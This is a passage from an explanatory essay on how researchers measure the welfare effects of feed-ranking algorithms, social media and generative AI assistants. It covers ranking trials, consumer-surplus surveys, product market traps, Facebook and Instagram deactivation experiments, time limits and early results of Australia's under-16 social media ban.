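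The rankings also made people's reported experiences slightly worse, by 0.038 SD, mostly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that bad news is depressing and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. *Add News* was thus among the best rankings for reducing polarisation but among the worst for users' experience, and it didn't detectably improve their knowledge of the news. Across all five rankings, trust in other people rose slightly, by 1.7 points out of 100, but well-being, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence didn't change significantly.

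### What these trials leave out

A trial on a few thousand people can misjudge the effect of changing everybody's feed, partly because users influence one another.

Suppose a new ranking directly narrows each user's gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees, and each degree of narrowing among her contacts narrows her own gap by 0.3 degrees. If she alone gets the new ranking, the effect is 1.5 degrees. If everybody gets it, her contacts' change adds 0.45, their response to one another adds 0.135, and so on, up to a total of about 2.1. Nobody knows whether 0.3 is the right figure. Stray and colleagues expect these effects between users to help, citing evidence that less polarised users like and share posts that are less polarising.

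The people who write posts would react too. A politician who gets attention by insulting opponents has no reason to stop because a few thousand volunteers no longer see the insults. If a whole platform stopped promoting insults, she might try something else. Stray and colleagues think such reactions could matter more than the effects between users. Trials with a browser extension can't detect them, since they mostly rearrange posts that people wrote for the old ranking. Some authors would write more constructively, but others would just learn to sound constructive enough to pass the classifier, as Goodhart's law would predict.

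The extensions also worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. In the six-month trial, the extension started from the top 30 to 50 items that each platform had already selected. A company could apply a new ranking to every device and every available post. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger reduction in polarisation than they measured if platforms used their rankings.

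Slow effects are the hardest to study. Piccardi changed people's feeds for a week and surveyed them the day after the study ended. Gauthier's study lasted seven weeks and Stray's six months. Stray and colleagues suggest that six months was enough, because technology companies find that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months. Three months is a reasonable estimate for habits such as how often people open an app. It's less convincing for political loyalties, which may take years to form, or for someone who first encountered politics through a feed at 14.

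Long trials also lose participants. Only 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed Stray's extension kept it for a week and answered a survey, and the last survey got 3,739 responses. The team found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups, so the losses shouldn't have created a false effect. But people who keep a research tool on their computer for months may respond to a feed differently from other people.

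### When a change of opinion counts as a harm

Gauthier's experiment shows that X's algorithm made some people more conservative on several issues, but not that anyone was worse off. A reader who thinks voters had been neglecting immigration and crime might consider the change an improvement. Calling it a harm requires a further premise, and there are several possible ones.

One could argue that the new opinions are harmful if they lead to policies that make people's lives worse. Showing this would require evidence about how people voted and whether the resulting policies made lives worse. The experiment measured neither, and it found no effect on which party people identified with. A small change in opinion could still matter in a close election.

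A second argument is that a feed leaves people worse informed if it persuades them by showing them falsehoods or hiding relevant facts. X's algorithm showed fewer posts from news organisations, which gives some reason for concern. But Gauthier and colleagues measured whether opinions became more conservative, not whether they became less accurate. Some of the questions, such as how much priority crime deserves, don't have a purely factual answer.

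The premise could instead be about how the change happened. People who chose an app to follow their friends didn't ask it to influence their politics, and most of them can't tell that it did. If one company can shift millions of people's opinions without their knowledge, that may be objectionable whichever way they move. This argument doesn't depend on the critic's politics, so a conservative could accept it too. It still needs some account of which influences are acceptable, because no way of ordering posts is neutral. Even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. Newspaper editors also choose what goes on the front page, but readers usually know the paper's politics and can buy another one.

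Affective polarisation looks more like a harm in itself, since few people want to live among neighbours who despise them. Researchers often add that it weakens support for democracy and can lead to violence. Stray and colleagues cite work supporting this view but acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence of a link. Their own trial reduced polarisation without significantly changing support for partisan violence. Disliking a party can also be reasonable if it has behaved badly, and a thermometer rating can't distinguish justified anger from prejudice. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict more constructive, not eliminate it.

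## Economic measures: what people would pay and what firms produce

Political opinions and warmth towards opponents have no common unit, so it's hard to weigh a gain in one against a loss in the other. Economists try to get round this by measuring everything in money. Their best-known measure, gross domestic product (GDP), is the value, at market prices, of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Prices reflect value fairly well for bread and haircuts, but badly for feeds and chat assistants, because most people pay nothing for them.

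The advertising that funds a feed affects the national accounts, but advertisers pay for attention, and the amount has little to do with how much users would miss the feed. A free service can even lower GDP. If a driver stops buying road atlases because her phone has maps, the atlas sales disappear from the statistics, even though she gets lost less often. By contrast, the Stanford economist David Nguyen notes in *What is generative AI worth?* that accidents and pollution can raise GDP because somebody pays for the repairs.

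**Consumer surplus** is the value people put on a good beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would have paid $30 for a taxi ride that cost $20 has a surplus of $10. If the ride had been free, her surplus would have been $30.

### Paying people to go without

Economists can often estimate surplus from how much people buy at different prices. That doesn't work for a service that has always been free, so researchers offer people money to give it up for a while. The smallest sum a person would take is her willingness to accept. The method also works for goods that cost money. Someone offered money to give up coffee for a month can take into account what she would save by not buying it.

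In a 2019 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers used large online experiments of this kind to value free digital goods. With other economists, they then developed GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which is meant to supplement GDP by counting the surplus people get from new and free goods.

In the simplest version, each person sees one randomly chosen offer of money to give up the service and accepts or declines. The researchers then plot the share of people who would keep the service at each price, and the area under that curve is the average value per user. Suppose half of all users would give up the service for nothing and the other half would require $100. The share keeping the service is then 50% at every price up to $100 and zero above it, so the area is 0.5 × $100 = $50, the average of $0 and $100.

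### The value of chat assistants to Americans

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied this method to tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for an amount between $1 and $500. They then multiplied the average monthly value by the number of users and by 12.

| Survey | Average value per month | Median value per month | US users | Total surplus per year |
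|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98.00 | $3.39 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |

Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), earlier estimated this surplus at $97 billion for 2024, when four large suppliers earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States. Nguyen reports the latest figure, $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly.

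In March 2026 the median user would have given up every AI tool for a month for $11.48, far less than the average of $124.50. (The paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another.) About 12% of people refused even $500. They are counted at $500 each in the average, so they account for about $60 of it, or nearly half. If everybody valued the tools as the median user does, the total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion.

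The larger figure may still be right, since some people may get enormous value from these tools, and capping their answers at $500 probably understates it. Frequent users and people who used AI at work placed a higher value on it, as you would expect. But the total depends heavily on how a minority answered a hypothetical question, and people may refuse an imaginary $500 more readily than a real one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that the bias is probably similar in each survey, which would make the estimated growth in value more reliable than the estimated level.

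Even a perfect estimate of consumer surplus would leave a lot out. It doesn't subtract the cost of running the service, so if a company loses money on its free users, its investors are paying for part of those users' surplus. A prioritarian would also object that it gives every dollar the same weight, although $50 may matter much more to a student than to a surgeon.

Temptation can also distort people's answers. The woman who scrolls until midnight might demand $50 to give up her feed because she finds it hard to stop. Her answer would then partly measure the app's pull on her, as session lengths do in Kleinberg's model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study isn't a full welfare analysis and that it omits effects including digital addiction and the loss of expertise.

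### When personalisation helps shoppers

Online shopping is a better setting for the revealed-preference argument, since customers see a price and spend their own money. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov study a large online retailer that randomly showed customers either a personalised ranking or a uniform list of bestsellers. Customers who saw the personalised ranking searched more and bought more.

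More purchases could simply mean that the retailer had become better at selling, so the researchers built a model of how customers search and used it to estimate both consumer surplus and what the retailer was optimising for. They found that the ranking favoured profitable products to some extent but still increased consumer surplus substantially.

Both can be true because, as with political feeds, whether the algorithm helps depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a customer is looking for a lamp. The first lamp on the bestseller list would give her a surplus of $10, and the best one in the shop would give her $20. The personalised ranking puts first a third lamp that would give her $17 and earn the retailer more. She loses $3 compared with an ideal ranking but gains $7 compared with the bestseller list.

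Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe the gains as substantial but unevenly distributed. One would expect people with unusual tastes to benefit most, because a bestseller list already suits people with common tastes.

Donnelly and his co-authors suggest that retailers may have good reason to serve customers well, because they want repeat business. That reason is weaker for a shop with no serious competitors. Consumer surplus also excludes losses to rival shops and to sellers that the ranking moves down the page.

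### When people would pay for everyone to leave

Economists usually estimate surplus by asking how much money a person would need to leave a service while everybody else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024; published in the *American Economic Review*, 2025) that this can be badly misleading for social media. Someone may want a lot of money to be the only person leaving Instagram and still wish that it didn't exist.

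The researchers tested this on American college students in the summer of 2023. The main sample had 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users, and a second survey had 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users. Users considered three ways of giving up the app for four weeks. In the first, they left and everybody else stayed. In the second, the researchers had also offered the other participating students at their university money to leave. In the third, all the participating students left together, and respondents could offer to pay for this or ask to be paid. Non-users answered only the third question.

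| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| User leaves after others get offers too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants leave (users' answers) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants leave (non-users' answers) | Would pay $65 | Would pay $39 |

These figures are averages. The app's presence on campus had a negative value for 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users, and for 83% of people who didn't use TikTok and 56% of those who didn't use Instagram.

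The researchers set up the payments so that students did best by answering honestly. A computer would draw an offer, and if it was more than a selected student had demanded, she would get that amount for leaving. Suppose she would willingly leave for $50 or more. If she demands $80 and the computer offers $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she demands $30 and it offers $40, she has to leave for $10 less than her true minimum.

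### How positive surplus becomes a loss

The TikTok figures show how the usual measure can have the wrong sign. We can treat the average answers as one student's and set that student's welfare at $0 if nobody on campus uses TikTok.

1. She would pay $24 for everyone to leave, so her welfare is −$24 when everyone, including her, uses the app.
2. She wants $55 to leave alone, so being the only one without it must be $55 worse than that. Her welfare would be −$79.
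3. The usual method compares using the app (−$24) with being left out (−$79) and records a surplus of $55.
4. Comparing using the app with a campus where nobody has it gives a loss of $24.

For 100 such students, an economist using the standard method would report a benefit of $5,500, when the students are actually $2,400 worse off than they would be without TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, meaning that people choose to use a product they would prefer not to exist. In symbols, let u(1, X) be a person's welfare if she uses the product when a share X of other people do, and let u(0, X) be her welfare if she doesn't. For a free product:

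Standard surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

Value of the product's existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

Most earlier work assumed that other people's use does not affect non-users, in which case u(0, X) equals u(0, 0) and both formulas give the same answer. If non-users suffer from being left out, the first formula overstates the benefit.

A trap can develop even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose being off an app costs a student 80 cents for every 1% of the campus that uses it, while using it always leaves her $24 worse off than if the app didn't exist. She stays away while only enthusiasts use it. Once more than 30% of the campus has joined, staying away costs her more than $24, so she joins too, which makes staying away slightly more costly for the others.

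She couldn't necessarily escape by persuading her friends to quit. In the second situation, users still wanted $39 on average to leave TikTok, even though the researchers had offered other students money to leave. An agreement to quit might therefore fail, because many who signed it would be tempted to go back. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some may enjoy being among the few with access, or may use the app mainly to follow the world beyond campus.

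The trap also lets companies increase use without improving their product, by making it more unpleasant not to have it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's green bubbles, which show iPhone users when they are texting somebody without an iPhone and have created a social stigma around not having one. A feed that maximises return visits could do something similar by promoting posts that disappear after a day, which would raise its engagement figures by making it more unpleasant to stay away.

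### How strong is the evidence for a trap?

The students who took part weren't typical even of students. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users approached were willing to share their account names, a condition of taking part. When asked directly, 57% of the willing Instagram users preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of the unwilling ones. The average for the two groups, weighted by size, is still just under half.

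The planned mass departure was also unlikely, and it never happened. It required the researchers to recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, but their recruitment panel covered about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. Students put the chance of it happening at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no less negative about Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues admit that their wording came close to deception.

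The students' answers may just reflect a dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones. To check this, the researchers asked 272 users of map apps the same questions. Their answers implied that the apps' existence was clearly worth having, and only 5% preferred a world without them. But even these users valued the apps' existence less than their own access, so a general dislike of technology may explain part of the gap for social media.

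The case against Instagram is weaker than the case against TikTok. Users would have paid $6 on average for everyone to leave Instagram, but the median user would have wanted $10 to accept everyone leaving. A majority vote among these users would therefore have kept Instagram, at least for those four weeks. The ranking reversed when users were asked directly whether they would prefer to live in a world without the app, with 57% of Instagram users and 33% of TikTok users saying yes. A worldwide ban differs from a month without the app on campus, so the answers needn't match, but the reversal is a reason not to treat any one percentage as precise.

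Students might also be happy for everyone to leave TikTok because they would all meet on another app. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban forced everybody off TikTok than if they alone left it. The campus experiment therefore can't establish that students would be better off with no social media. However, the researchers cite earlier work suggesting that people who leave these apps mostly turn to offline life or other online activities.

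In a later summary, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) accept that college students aren't representative but think the same effects probably exist elsewhere, with different magnitudes. I think the experiment still shows that a high price for leaving a product while others stay doesn't prove that the product makes its users better off. Anyone who relies on that price should also consider how users would fare if nobody had the product. Deactivation experiments address the separate question of whether people feel better after leaving.

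### Could AI assistants become a trap too?

The $183 billion estimate for generative AI comes from asking people whether they would give up AI while everyone else kept it. Some may want to keep it because it's useful and others because they fear falling behind, and the survey can't separate these motives.

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) looked for the second motive among parents of teenagers. In the first experiment, 993 American parents said how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. The amount rose by more than 60%, or about $11, as the share of other teenagers in their state using AI went from 20% to 80%.

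The researchers also told some parents about a field experiment in which students with unrestricted access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on cognitive skills, but were willing to pay about as much as before. Of these parents, 57% preferred a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

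Parents who think this way are like spectators at a football match who stand because the row in front is standing. Each sees better than they would sitting down, but they might all prefer that everyone sat. The analogy is imperfect because the AI could also teach the child something. The experiment concerned schoolwork, where students compete for scarce places at good universities, so it is weak evidence about someone using a chatbot to fix a leaking tap. It is still a reason to think that part of the measured surplus reflects competition between users.

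### From a faster task to a useful product

Companies sell much of what they produce, so gains at work should be easier to find in official statistics than gains at home. The usual measure is productivity, or output per hour worked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite several studies in which generative AI helped people in particular occupations work faster or better. But a large gain on one task can become a small gain for the company and none for its customers.

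In an invented example, programmers at a software company spend 40% of their time writing code and the rest on meetings, design and testing. An AI assistant doubles the speed at which they write code. Work that took 100 hours now takes 80, so each programmer can finish 25% more changes to the software. But colleagues must still check every change and can handle only 10% more, and nobody wants the extra features.

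| Stage | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Code written per hour of coding | 100% |
| Job | Changes finished per programmer | 25% |
| Output | Changes released to customers | 10% |
| Use | Number of customers | 0% |

A report on this company could truthfully give its gain as 100% or as zero. The 100% figure is the most flattering and usually the easiest to collect, since a computer can count lines of code, but Goodhart's law suggests it would make a poor target.

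The number of customers can also mislead by understating the benefit. Closing a security hole might not attract new customers, but it could protect existing ones from data theft. The programmers might also use the time they save to go home earlier, which would benefit them even if the company released nothing extra.

Surveys of how much people use AI at work are less informative than they seem. In the March 2026 survey, users estimated that AI supported about 20% of their work on average, with a median of 10%. "Supported" meant only that AI was directly involved in completing a task, so a worker could count an hour spent correcting a chatbot's report.

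### Signs of AI in national productivity

Economists disagree about when the gains from individual tasks will show up in national figures. In the first version of *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas wrote that they hadn't yet. He changed his mind in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the American data. He now thinks the data shows signs of a boost from AI, though he says this isn't the final word.

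The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* gives the argument for this view. Official statisticians cut their estimate of American job growth by about 403,000, while GDP grew by 3.7% in the fourth quarter. If fewer workers than first estimated produced that GDP, output per worker must have been higher than it had seemed.

But The Decoder points out that the data are noisy and that spending on AI infrastructure, rather than the use of AI, may explain the growth. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever does anything useful with it. Brynjolfsson also co-founded an AI consulting firm, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. That is a reason to seek confirmation from people without such an interest, for the surplus estimates as well.

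Weak productivity figures wouldn't settle the matter either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that gains from a major new technology often lag behind its adoption. Factories, for example, gained most from electric motors after owners had rearranged the machines around them. Such delays are plausible, but they make the optimistic view hard to refute in the early years. That view would be easier to test if optimists said in advance how large a gain they expected and by when.

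### Who gains when output rises

Higher productivity can mean higher pay, lower prices, bigger profits or fewer jobs, and the productivity figure is the same in each case. In the March 2026 survey, about 20% of AI users thought it very or somewhat likely that new technology would eliminate their job within five years. They may know little about their employer's plans, and the question covered robots and other automation as well as AI.

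Total employment is a poor guide to what happens to young people, because companies can shrink a department by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anybody. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people and normally hires 5,000 graduates a year. If it hires 20% fewer graduates, total employment ends the year only 1% lower than it would have been.

Graduate unemployment might not rise either, because it counts only people who are out of work and looking for it. A would-be programmer who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, and one who goes back to university usually isn't looking for work. Young people's employment can therefore fall in the occupations most exposed to AI while the graduate unemployment rate stays flat.

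To attribute such a fall to AI, a researcher would need to rule out other causes. Higher interest rates can lead technology companies to cut hiring at the same time as their staff start using AI. Comparing younger and older workers within the same company rules out causes that affect both equally, but companies short of money often cut junior hiring first, with or without AI. To measure what the would-be programmer lost by working in the shop, a researcher would need years of records on her pay and some idea of whether she liked the job, in addition to employment data.

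## How people feel: experiments on leaving or limiting social media

To measure subjective well-being, researchers more or less have to ask people how they feel. Several research teams have paid or told people to stay off social media for a few weeks and then asked them.

### What a mood survey can miss

In some surveys, people rate their life as a whole from 0 to 10. In others, they report how often they felt happy or anxious in recent weeks, or answer questions sent to their phones during the day. Phone questions rely less on memory but miss anyone too busy to answer. Researchers often average several answers into one index.

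People adapt to changes, which can hide a lasting harm. Someone who moves next to a railway may be miserable for a month and cheerful after a year, even though the trains still wake her. Adaptation is also a problem for short trials, because the relief or boredom of quitting an app may wear off after the last survey.

People also use the answer options differently, so two people who feel the same way may choose "often" and "sometimes". Random assignment mostly balances these differences between groups, but not if leaving the app changes how people use the scale. A student who no longer sees her classmates' holiday photos may rate the same mood higher because she is comparing her life with fewer glamorous ones.

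Participants know which group they are in, and this is the hardest problem to remove. A drug trial can hide this by giving half the patients a placebo, but there is no equivalent for quitting Facebook. People who have read that social media is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to.

### Two trials that paid people to leave

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. They asked each person how much money it would take to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, and the median answer was about $100. Among those who asked for less than $102, they paid a random group to deactivate and let the rest carry on as usual.

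Leaving social media improved subjective well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. People who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They also knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. A hedonist would therefore call the change an improvement, while an objective-list theorist who counts knowledge as a good would have to weigh the gain in well-being against the loss of knowledge about the news.

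The second trial was much larger and used Meta's own records of who logged in. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. All of them had agreed to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week. A random 27% were paid $150 to stay off for six weeks, and the rest were paid $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because the comparison group also left briefly, everyone knew they were in a study about quitting, which should have reduced differences in what the two groups expected.

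After the election, the researchers asked people how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks, with five possible answers from "never" to "all of the time". In the table, a plus sign always means people felt better.

| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| All three feelings combined | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| Happiness | +0.064 SD | +0.044 SD |
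| Depression | +0.039 SD | +0.026 SD |
| Anxiety | +0.028 SD | +0.024 SD |
| Time on the app itself | −37 minutes a day | −20 minutes a day |
| Time on all phone apps | −9 minutes a day | No significant change |

These are small effects. The Facebook result would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. On the original five-point scale, happiness rose by 0.053 points, as if one person in 19 had moved up a step, say from "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook did about 22% as much and leaving Instagram about 15%. (The paper's text gives those two percentages the wrong way round.)

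The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result would pass the usual 5% significance test by itself, but the team tested 61 outcomes, mostly political, and would expect about three to pass by chance. After they corrected for this, the Instagram result no longer passed.

Among Instagram users, women aged 18 to 24 gained most, at 0.111 SD. Every other group's gain was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger users. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, and the difference between the four Instagram groups narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. The result for young women therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

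Most participants complied. During the last five weeks, about 90% of the comparison group used the app on a typical day, compared with 15–20% of those paid to stay away. The researchers scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect of not using the app at all, which raised the Facebook estimate only from about 0.052 to 0.060 standard deviations.

The timing of the final survey may have shrunk the effect. Participants' accounts were restored on 4 November, but they answered the survey between 4 and 18 November, so someone who answered on the last day was partly describing two weeks back on the app. The result also may not apply to other users, because fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment.

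### Why people who feel better still want paying

If leaving Facebook makes people slightly happier, it seems odd that they want to be paid to leave. The product trap from Bursztyn's campus experiment doesn't explain this, because people in a trap are worse off if they leave on their own. In both deactivation trials, people left on their own and felt better on average.

One explanation is that people want more from Facebook than a good mood. A woman may use it to hear about a neighbour's funeral or to run the football club's page. She could be a little calmer without it and still reasonably ask for $100 to give it up. On a desire account of welfare, her price may be a better guide to how well off she is than her mood.

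People may also misjudge what leaving will be like. In the 2018 trial, people who had spent four weeks off Facebook later valued it less and used it much less. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual methods may therefore overstate consumer surplus. But the first valuations may have been accurate when people gave them, and four weeks away may have broken a habit, making it easier to leave again.

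The prices and the mood effects also partly describe different people. Someone whose grandchildren post all their photos on Facebook might have asked for $500 to stay off it, and both trials excluded people with prices that high. A high average price among all users is therefore compatible with a small improvement in mood among those who would accept less.

### The dispute about teenagers

The trial with Meta included nobody under 18, but the most heated argument is about adolescents. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch made the case against social media in a chapter of the 2026 World Happiness Report, and an essay in Haidt's newsletter, After Babel, updates that case. They draw on seven lines of evidence, including surveys, randomised trials, natural experiments and testimony. They also point to direct harms that don't depend on average mood, such as cyberbullying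 and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images).

There is plenty of survey evidence. One analysis found that each extra hour a day on social media was associated with 13% higher odds of depressive symptoms. If 20 in 100 teenagers had symptoms, about 22 in 100 would have them among those who spent an extra hour a day. The link is stronger for girls than for boys. But unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones, or trouble at home may cause both.

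Haidt and Rausch therefore emphasise randomised trials. The largest review they cite, which members of their research lab helped write, pooled 35 studies with 7,160 participants. Breaks of at least a week reduced depressive symptoms by 0.21 SD and anxiety by 0.27 SD. A separate review of 32 trials found reductions of 0.19 and 0.28 SD respectively. These effects are similar to those of school programmes to prevent depression (0.21) and not far below those of psychotherapy for young people (0.29). By the first review's rough estimate, which assumes that heavy use causes depressive symptoms, halving the number of heavy users could prevent 8.7% of cases.

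Critics reply that the effects are too small to matter, too uncertain to trust, or both. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, told Reason (*No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health*, 2025) that 0.21 SD is the threshold for telling real psychological effects from noise. The results from the trial with Meta fall below that threshold, and the pooled figures for depression are right at it.

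"Noise" is a slightly misleading word here, because chance is unlikely to explain an effect of 0.060 SD in a trial where 17,802 people answered the final Facebook survey. Ferguson's threshold makes more sense as protection against errors that don't shrink as a study grows, such as participants reporting what they think the researchers hope to hear. Even so, a real effect can be too small for people to notice in themselves.

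The survey evidence may also be unreliable. Allcott and colleagues set aside the random assignment in their experiment and instead compared heavier with lighter users, or followed the same people over time. The resulting estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, sometimes showing harm where there was benefit or the reverse. Their participants were adults, but there's no obvious reason the same methods would work better on 14-year-olds.

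Much of the remaining dispute is about whether to believe the pooled results of small trials, which suggest an effect of about 0.2 SD, or the very large trial with Meta, which suggests about 0.05 SD. Small trials tend to overestimate effects, partly because journals prefer striking results. In one trial of only 140 people, a week off social media improved well-being by 0.47 SD. But the larger estimates might be right for young people who give up all their social media apps. The Meta trial removed one app at a time, and most of its participants were older.

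Most participants in the pooled trials were students and other young adults, so the trials don't settle the question for teenagers either. Nowak (2026), in *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?*, describes a lack of clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents. They could still seriously harm a minority.

### When people ignore a time limit

Going without an app for six weeks is hard, so some researchers test daily limits instead. In a 2018 study, Melissa Hunt and colleagues told American undergraduates to spend no more than ten minutes a day on each of three apps. Loneliness fell, as did depressive symptoms among students who had many at the start, but most other measures showed no difference.

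Andrea Howard of Carleton University and her students tried to repeat this result in four experiments. The Association for Psychological Science describes them in *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, ahead of their publication in *Clinical Psychological Science*. The first three experiments included 644 iPhone users under 30, who sent in screenshots of their screen time. Some of them had to limit social media for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day. None of the limits produced a meaningful improvement in well-being.

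But hardly anyone kept to the limits. Participants had started at nearly three hours a day. Of the 346 people with a limit who supplied later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes in even one week. The fourth experiment, with 229 people, raised the limit to an hour and added daily reminders. More than half the people with a limit never met it during the 21 days, and two met it every day. The group's use fell a little but did not differ significantly from everyone else's.

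Suppose keeping to the limit improves a person's mood by 0.2 SD, but only one person in ten keeps to it. If the other nine change nothing, the group's average rises by only 0.02 SD. With 300 people in each group, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 0.1 SD in either direction, so nobody would spot the benefit.

The researchers couldn't fix the estimate by scaling it up, as the team working with Meta did. That team divided by 0.87, which barely changes a result, but dividing by 0.1 makes both the result and its margin of error ten times larger. Comparing the few who obeyed with everyone else wouldn't work well either, because someone who can cut three hours to 30 minutes is probably unusual in other ways.

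The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how using less social media affects people. They better show what happens when ordinary young adults are told to use less, which is roughly what a doctor's leaflet or a phone's built-in timer does. Most carry on as before and feel no better. Howard thinks people who want to change may still benefit from gradual cuts and continued support.

A smaller trial supports her. Dolan (2026), in *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness*, reports that a one-hour limit helped young adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety. According to Gazeta.ru's *Назван простой и эффективный способ снизить чувство одиночества* (2026), the trial had 219 students aged 17 to 25 who used social media for at least two hours a day. After three weeks, the group with the limit was less lonely, while loneliness in the other group had hardly changed.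 These students had more room to improve than Howard's participants and may have had more reason to try.

Observational research on distressed young adults points the same way but is weaker evidence. HealthDay's *Cutting Back On Social Media Could Ease Depression, Anxiety In Young Adults* (2026) describes a study of nearly 2,400 Americans who had such symptoms and used social media often. About 14% of them became infrequent users, and their symptoms improved. But they chose to cut back, and some may have done so because they were already recovering and going out more.

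### Differences between teenagers and between apps

Averages are misleading if the same app cheers up one teenager and depresses another. A Dutch team followed 479 people aged 14 to 18 for 100 days in 2023, asking daily about their social media use, well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends. The team compared each teenager's days with one another, so lasting differences between teenagers, such as family income, can't explain why a teenager felt worse on days when they used an app more.

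Bernard (2026) reports in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health* that for almost 60% of the teenagers, heavier use went with a decline in at least two of the three measures and an improvement in none. For 13.6%, the results were mixed. For example, a girl might feel closer to her friends but think less of herself on days when she used social media more. The team couldn't reliably predict from age or gender which pattern a teenager would have.

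The results also differed by app. More time on TikTok and YouTube was generally associated with feeling worse, and the results for Instagram were slightly better. More time on WhatsApp and Snapchat, which people mainly use to talk to friends, was more often associated with no change or with feeling better.

This looks worse for social media than the critics' case suggests, but the study can't separate cause from effect. A boy may spend the evening on YouTube because he had a bad day at school, and a girl may send her friends more messages because she already feels close to them. Bernard points out that the researchers sometimes used causal language, despite a footnote warning that the study was only descriptive.

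### First results from Australia's ban

A nationwide ban would remove everybody at once, which no deactivation trial does, so it might offer a cleaner test. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later.

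| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Reported feelings of missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

These figures come from Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026). The regulator mainly blames the platforms. Given reports in *More than 80% of kids still using social media despite ban* that more than half of the 803 children surveyed said no platform had asked them to confirm their age, and that 37% kept access by listing their age as 16 or over. Time spent on offline activities changed little or not at all. The Greek news site enikos.gr reports in *Αυστραλία* that over 65% of the children said the ban had made no difference to their lives.

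A separate study by the University of Newcastle in Australia reached a similar conclusion. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that the researchers followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms after three months. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover. If use would otherwise have risen among the younger group too, the ban had a slightly larger effect than a before-and-after comparison suggests.

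The ban has the same problem as Howard's time limits. The share of children using restricted platforms fell by only 4.4 percentage points. If leaving them improved a child's mood by 0.2 SD, the average across all children would rise by less than 0.01 SD, which is too small for a survey of 803 people to detect. These early figures therefore can't show whether removing social media helps teenagers.

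The drop in feelings of missing out is more interesting, because fewer accounts could mean fewer children who feel left out, as we would expect from Bursztyn's product trap. But most of the children's friends were still on social media, and the survey had no comparison group of children without a ban. The regulator's evaluation will run for two years, with help from Stanford's Social Media Lab. Better age checks would make the later results much more informative.

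### How much of the effect is the ranking?

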